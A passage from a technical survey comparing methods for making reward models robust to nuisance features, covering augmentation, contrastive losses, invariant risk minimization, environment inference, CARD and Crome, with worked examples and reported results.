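FLORA works only if someone marks the objects that matter, and augmentation works only if someone picks alterations that don't affect the correct label. Comparing their robustness therefore also means comparing how much the designers knew and whether they were right. The table lists the prior knowledge each kind of method requires.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What shift it can cover | What happens if the information is wrong |
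|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images and clips | A transformation that keeps the label correct | Changes like those the transformation makes | The reward ignores a task feature, such as the towel's colour |
| Randomized simulator | A program for the true reward and a range for each property | Settings inside the range | Outside the range, the reward is unconstrained |
| Answers borrowed from other prompts | The rule that on-topic answers beat off-topic ones | Features that don't depend on the prompt, such as length | A harmful on-topic answer outranks harmless text |
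| Rewritten answers and ties | A list of task features and a reliable rewriter | Changes of style that the ties contain | The reward ignores errors that the rewriter introduced |
| Contrastive losses | Pairs that count as the same and pairs that don't | Whatever differs within the matching pairs | The encoder keeps the lamp or drops the drawer |
| Independence penalties | A measurement of each nuisance feature | Changes in the measured features | Unmeasured features remain, and quality that goes with a measured one is lost |
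| Invariant risk minimization | The environment of each example | Features whose link to the label differed in training | A nuisance feature with a stable link stays, and a task feature with an unstable link goes |
| Rewards from object motion | The objects that matter | Changes of camera, light and background | The reward can't respond to anything else |

Most of these entries follow from how the methods work. For contrastive losses, independence penalties and IRM, there are also theorems.

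### What the alterations leave unchanged

Under certain conditions, contrastive training on altered images recovers exactly those features that the alterations never change. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They call the unchanged features content and the others style. For an encoder $g$ with outputs between 0 and 1, an image $x$ and its altered copy $\tilde x$, they study the loss

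$$\mathbb E\big[\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2\big]-H(g(x)).$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when the outputs spread evenly over their range. It has the same role as the negatives in InfoNCE, and InfoNCE approximates this loss when it uses many negatives. According to the theorem, the output of an encoder that minimizes this loss contains all the information about the content and nothing else.

Suppose an image has two independent features, the drawer's opening and the lamp's colour, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The alteration draws a new lamp colour at random, and the encoder outputs one number. If that number is the drawer's opening, it is evenly spread and the same for the original and altered images, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. If it is the lamp's colour, the average squared difference between the two images' outputs is 1/6, so the loss is also 1/6. If the output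 is constant, its entropy is minus infinity, so the loss is infinite.

The proof assumes that the image is a smooth and reversible function of its features, which rules out a gripper hidden behind a bowl. The features must be continuous, every combination of them must be possible, and each style feature must have some chance of changing in any direction. The encoder must have as many outputs as there are content features. If a clock on the wall stays the same along with the drawer, the clock also counts as content, and an encoder with a single output will mix the two. An encoder with too many outputs uses the spare ones for style.

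Real alterations don't fit these assumptions closely. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders with InfoNCE on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object, then tried to predict each feature from the embeddings. In the table, random guessing would identify the kind of object 14% of the time. Scores in the other columns run from 0 (no information) to 1.

| Alterations | Kind of object | Object's position | Background colour |
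|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 42% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 14% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour changes | 100% | 0.69 | 0.02 |

With crops alone, the encoder learned the background colour and nothing about the object. Adding colour changes removed this shortcut, and the object could then be identified every time. Its position remained partly readable even though cropping changes it, probably because position depends on other features in these images, so the encoder reveals it indirectly. Even if cropping and recolouring work well for object recognition, a developer can't assume they will suit a reward model that needs to notice where the drawer is.

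### More environments than nuisance features

IRM can fail even with correct environment labels if there are too few environments. Two laboratories were enough in the drawer example, which had one nuisance feature, but they would not be enough with two nuisance features.

Let the success label $y$ be 1 or −1, and suppose the model receives measurements of the drawer, the lamp and the camera angle. Each is normally distributed with variance 1. The drawer's mean is $y$ in every laboratory, while the other means vary:

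| Laboratory | Lamp | Camera angle | Lamp plus angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | $2y$ | $y$ | $3y$ |
| B (training) | $y$ | $2y$ | $3y$ |
| C (test) | $-y$ | $-y$ | $-2y$ |

The lamp and the camera angle each have an unstable relationship with the label, but their sum has the same relationship with it in A and B. IRM therefore treats the sum as invariant, and uses it because it lowers the training loss. The best predictor based on the drawer and the sum is right 99% of the time in A and B but 20% of the time in C. A predictor based on the drawer alone is right 84% of the time in all three.

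Adding a third training laboratory with means of $2y$ and $2y$ would show that the sum's mean varies between laboratories, since it would be $4y$ there instead of $3y$. Adding one with means of $3y$ and 0 would not, because the sum's mean would still be $3y$. A new laboratory therefore helps only if it changes the mean of the sum.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the general rule for linear models with normally distributed features, unlimited data and an exactly enforced IRM constraint. With $E$ environments and $d$ nuisance features, IRM finds the right predictor if $E>d$, apart from degenerate cases like the one just described. If $E\le d$ and no environment's means are a combination of the others', some predictor that uses $d+1-E$ combinations of nuisance features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the right one. For 5 task features and 100 nuisance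 features, the threshold is 101 environments, while the earlier condition of Arjovsky and colleagues would require about 121.

Few reward datasets come close to this. Ovinnikov and colleagues used three groups of experts in their grid world, and a camera image has far more than two nuisance features.

For nonlinear models, even many environments give no such assurance. The proof constructs a predictor that uses only task features for inputs near the training data and every feature for inputs farther away. Hardly any training examples are in the second group, so the IRM penalty is almost zero, but nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different laboratory belong to it. More laboratories then help only if some of them resemble the place where the robot will work.

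### A floor on the error

Some methods force the representation to have the same distribution in every environment, for instance by training it against an adversary that tries to guess the environment. This causes unavoidable errors if the environments differ in how often attempts succeed.

Suppose 80% of the recorded attempts in laboratory A succeed, but only 40% in laboratory B. If the representations have the same distribution in both laboratories, the reward model must predict success equally often in both, say for a share $q$ of attempts. Its error rate is then at least $|0.8-q|$ in A and at least $|q-0.4|$ in B. These two bounds add up to at least 0.4 for any $q$. If both laboratories contribute equally many attempts, at least 20% of the predictions are wrong, even if every label is correct and the drawer is plainly visible.

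Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a version that also covers representations that match only approximately. For yes-or-no labels and a single predictor,

$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\ge\tfrac12\,(d_Y-d_Z)^2\qquad\text{if } d_Y\ge d_Z.$$

Here $d_Y$ is the distance between the two label distributions and $d_Z$ is the distance between the two distributions of representations. Both distances are square roots of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the example, $d_Z=0$ and the bound is 0.06, much weaker than the 0.4 from direct counting. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that matching representations while minimizing error in one setting is "fundamentally flawed" when the label rates differ.

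The same limit applies to a reward that must be independent of length. In the earlier example, 80% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones were correct. If half the answers are long, a yes-or-no verdict independent of length would be wrong for at least 20% of all answers. This limit doesn't explain every loss of accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests on film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced accuracy the most, even though it doesn't require equal rewards overall.

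Matching can also fail when success rates are equal, as an example from Zhao and colleagues shows when adapted to drawers. In laboratory A, the drawer moves right in the image as it closes. Laboratory B films from the other side, so the drawer moves left. An encoder could match the two sets of images perfectly by encoding closed drawers in A the same way as open ones in B. Any reward based on that encoding that is right about an image in A is then wrong about its counterpart in B, and the error rates in the two laboratories always add up to 100%. A reward that also used the camera's position would have made no errors.

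One test of the theory used three collections of handwritten and printed digits in which the digits were not equally common. An adversary with gradient reversal was used to match the representations. Accuracy on the new collection rose for the first few iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the original collection kept rising, so a developer who watched only the original collection would have trained for too long.

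Matching successes with successes and failures with failures removes the floor, but requires labels from both laboratories. IRM doesn't have this floor because it allows success rates to differ between them.

### Guessing the environments from a model's errors

If nobody recorded which laboratory each image came from, a program can try to infer useful groups. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) do this in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL). They first train an ordinary pooled model and freeze it. They then search for a division of the training examples into two groups that maximizes this model's IRMv1 penalty. Finally, they train a new model from scratch, using these groups as its environments.

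This can work better than using the real records. If the frozen model uses only the lamp, the division that most violates invariance puts the images where the lamp agrees with the label in one group and the rest in the other. The lamp then agrees with the label 100% of the time in one group and 0% in the other, a much larger difference than the 90% and 80% in the real laboratories. The drawer still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups, so IRM keeps it. In a dataset of land birds and water birds whose backgrounds usually match their habitat, EIIL improved accuracy on the hardest group by 18% relative to ordinary training.

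In place of environment labels, the method assumes that the pooled model relies mainly on the nuisance feature. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs such a model or advance knowledge of the feature. If a more careful annotator makes the drawer the stronger signal, the pooled model may rely on the drawer instead. The program then divides the images by whether the drawer agrees with the label. This makes the drawer appear completely unstable and the lamp stable, so IRM discards the drawer and keeps the lamp.

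### Two explanations of the same data

A better search can't solve this problem in general, because inputs and labels alone don't determine which features are invariant, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN*. Their example has the same percentages as the drawer data, and the table shows two ways the pooled images from A and B could have arisen.

| | Drawer agrees with label | Lamp agrees with label |
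|---|---|---|
| First explanation, laboratory A | 75% | 90% |
| First explanation, laboratory B | 75% | 80% |
| Second explanation, laboratory A | 70% | 85% |
| Second explanation, laboratory B | 80% | 85% |
| Pooled, under either explanation | 75% | 85% |

Under either explanation, the drawer and the lamp both agree with the label in 63.75% of the pooled images, only the lamp does in 21.25%, only the drawer does in 11.25%, and neither does in 3.75%, so no amount of pooled data can distinguish the two explanations. But the stable feature is the drawer under the first explanation and the lamp under the second. A method that uses only the pooled data must give the same answer under both, so it will be wrong under at least one.

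Lin and colleagues confirmed this with two versions of the coloured digits. In the standard version, shape is stable and colour is unstable, and the new version reverses this. The table shows accuracy after the unstable feature changed.

| Method | Knows the environments | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
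| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL matches IRM on the standard version, where its assumption holds, but does worse than guessing on the other. Testing only on the standard version would make EIIL appear to need no prior knowledge.

Checking a finished representation for invariance also requires environment labels. *CRIC* (Tang and Liu, 2024) proposes a score that compares average predictions across known environments after correcting for differences in their inputs. Lower scores mean more invariance. A constant representation gets a perfect score, so a developer also has to check accuracy.

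### Using other records

Many datasets have other records attached, such as the time or place of recording. Lin and colleagues use such an auxiliary variable to infer the environments. A small network reads only this variable and assigns each example to one of $K$ groups, possibly in fractions. The penalty is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w)-R_k(w_k)\big],$$

where $R_k(w)$ is the loss of the shared predictor in group $k$, and $R_k(w_k)$ is the loss after refitting the predictor to that group. The network looks for the grouping with the largest penalty, while the main model looks for features that keep it small.

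Instead of environment labels, the method needs an auxiliary variable that meets two conditions. First, once the task features are known, the variable must give no further information about the label. Second, for every nuisance feature, some grouping of the data by the variable must change that feature's relationship with the label. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, the method succeeds if both conditions hold and fails if either doesn't.

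In the drawer example, the date of each image would work as the auxiliary variable if the staff's lighting habits changed during the year. But if the annotator also became more careful, the drawer's agreement with the label would change too, and the method would penalize reliance on the drawer. The record of who labelled each example carries the same risk if some labellers are more accurate than others. An arbitrary number for each example, which is effectively what EIIL uses, can't serve as the auxiliary variable because it allows any grouping, including one by label.

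In one test with artificial data, the task feature matched the label 90% of the time throughout, while the nuisance feature matched it 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. Given time as the auxiliary variable, the method had a worst accuracy of 85.4% over four test settings, almost the same as the 85.5% for IRM, which was given the true environments. The worst accuracy was 57.3% for pooled training and 16.8% for EIIL.

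The choice of records greatly affected accuracy on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognize smiles and gender was the nuisance feature. The method was given other annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. Its worst accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, no better than pooled training, but rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with groups based on gender reached 75.0%. On satellite data from a new continent, location worked better than climate (66.1% against 62.5%). Lin and colleagues explain that climate directly helps predict the type of land cover, which violates the first condition.

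Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace the fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ with one learned during training, and report better results than a fixed weight in most tests. This saves the developer from choosing $\lambda$, but a better penalty can't make up for environments that are too similar.

### Imitation without environment labels

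In *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation*, Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues (2024) try to do adversarial imitation without environment labels. One encoder extracts a "state" from each observation, another extracts "noise", and a decoder reconstructs the observation from both. The three terms of the training loss reduce the reconstruction error, the statistical dependence between state and noise, and the effect of noise on the state.

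For the last term, the program looks for a small change to the noise that alters the state as much as possible. It decodes the result into a new observation, encodes that observation and repeats the process several times. The loss is the squared difference between the final state and the original one. This is like augmentation, except that the program finds the changes itself.

They tested the method on three simulated control tasks with added irrelevant variables and on a video game with rotated images. In environments not seen in training, its policies earned higher returns than those of five competing methods, two of which were given the environment labels.

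Jabri and colleagues explicitly assume that causal features stay invariant across environments. But the three loss terms don't determine which features go into the state. If the state contained only the lamp and the noise contained only the drawer, the two could still be independent, reconstruct the image and leave each other unchanged. Something else, such as the network design or how the rest of training uses the state, has to favour putting the right features in the state. This worked on four tasks, but the experiments don't show what would happen on a task where the nuisance feature is easier to learn. The demonstrations also came from five different environments, so the data contained the variation even without labels.

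### Several labellers instead of a measured bias

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves identifiability results for language reward models in two situations. A feature is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it up to a reversible change of scale or coordinates.

In the first situation, the developer has a measured proxy for the bias, such as length or the presence of a phrase. CARD splits the representation of a text into two parts, much as CausalRM does. The reward model uses only one part, which must be independent of the measurement. The theorem assumes that the measurement affects the distribution of every feature in the other part strongly enough to reveal it.

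This guarantee has the same limitation as an independence penalty, because the theorem defines a feature as free of bias if it is independent of the measurement. If longer answers are more often correct, correctness is not independent of length, so it ends up in the part withheld from the reward model. The theorem guarantees that the method recovers the features that fit its definition, but the developer still has to decide whether those are the right ones.

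In the second situation, nobody has measured the bias, but several labellers have scored the answers. The method assumes each labeller's score is a weighted sum of some of the features, plus noise. If one labeller cares about accuracy, clarity and length, and another about accuracy, clarity and politeness, it keeps only accuracy and clarity, which both labellers use. In place of a measurement of the bias, it assumes that every labeller uses all the task features and that no nuisance feature influences all of them. Length therefore stays in the reward if every labeller likes long answers, and clarity is lost if even one labeller ignores it.

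The theorem also requires the labellers' weights to vary in as many independent ways as there are features, which takes at least as many labellers as features. IRM has a similar requirement. The dataset must record who made each choice.

Ng and colleagues tested only the first situation. They planted the phrase from Wang and colleagues' flattery test in one dataset, and in another they made positive shoe reviews mention colour and negative ones mention size. They then weakened or reversed these associations in a series of test sets. The table gives each reward model's lowest accuracy on these test sets.

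| Reward model | Planted phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues' independence penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD did best on both, but 60% is poor for telling a positive shoe review from a negative one. A reward model trained only on the part meant to hold the bias reached 53%, so in the worst case the supposedly clean part did only seven points better. All the models used embeddings from BERT, an old and small language model, and the gap might differ with a current one.

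### Asking a language model which features matter

Crome avoids a hand-written list by asking a language model which features make an answer good. This is consistent with the result of Lin and colleagues, because the language model supplies prior knowledge from outside the dataset, along with the model's mistakes.

Some of these mistakes may be the ones the method is supposed to fix. Chatbots usually learn from preferences that can have the same biases. If such a chatbot wrongly lists "detail" or "format" as a task feature, the new reward model learns to respond to it.

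Suppose a developer builds training pairs that differ only in length. For 90% of them, the language model correctly classifies length as irrelevant, and the pair is labelled a tie. For the other 10%, it wrongly classifies length as a task feature, and the longer answer is labelled the winner. The average target is then 55%, which gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.20. That is half the bonus learned from labellers who choose the longer answer 60% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same language model doesn't reduce the bonus, because its mistakes always favour the longer answer.

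A stronger model may make fewer such mistakes. Crome's lead over RRM shrank with a weaker language model, though that model produced the rewrites as well as the lists. The lists are short and readable, so a person can check a few hundred of them, or compare the lists from two unrelated language models and look at where they disagree. This is much easier than finding a bias in a reward model's weights. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence, since they may have learned the same bias from similar data.

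### Which features vary and which should count

A developer can measure whether answer length varies and whether labellers respond to it by counting how often the longer answer wins, comparing groups of labellers, or showing people two versions of an answer that differ only in padding. These measurements can't settle whether length should affect the reward, which is a value judgement. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, the labellers may have been careless, or they may have wanted more thorough answers. The padding experiment can make the judgement easier, because few people would say that padding should count, while many would say that thoroughness should.

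The choice of method can settle such a judgement by accident. Suppose labellers in one country choose the more polite of two answers 70% of the time, and labellers in another country choose it 50% of the time. If the countries are used as environments, IRM treats politeness as a nuisance feature. It would keep politeness if both figures were 70%. Neither result depends on whether a chatbot ought to be polite. A company might reasonably want politeness from a customer service assistant but not care about it in a program that reviews code.

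The approach with several labellers has a similar effect. Ng and colleagues connect it to the aim of learning common human values from varied feedback, but it treats anything that matters to only some labellers as spurious. For instance, a labeller who uses a screen reader may prefer answers without tables because tables are hard to follow when read aloud. If the other labellers don't care, the method discards this preference along with everyone's personal quirks. Keeping only what all labellers share is a value judgement, and it disadvantages people with unusual needs.

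The right judgement can also change from one prompt to the next. A long answer is appropriate when a user asks for a detailed explanation, but not when the user asks for a yes or no. A uniform length penalty can't make this distinction, but a list of task features written for each prompt can. Even a correct list doesn't specify how much each feature should count, such as whether a rude but accurate answer should beat a polite one with a small mistake. Those weights still have to come from people's preferences, or from someone who decides on their behalf.
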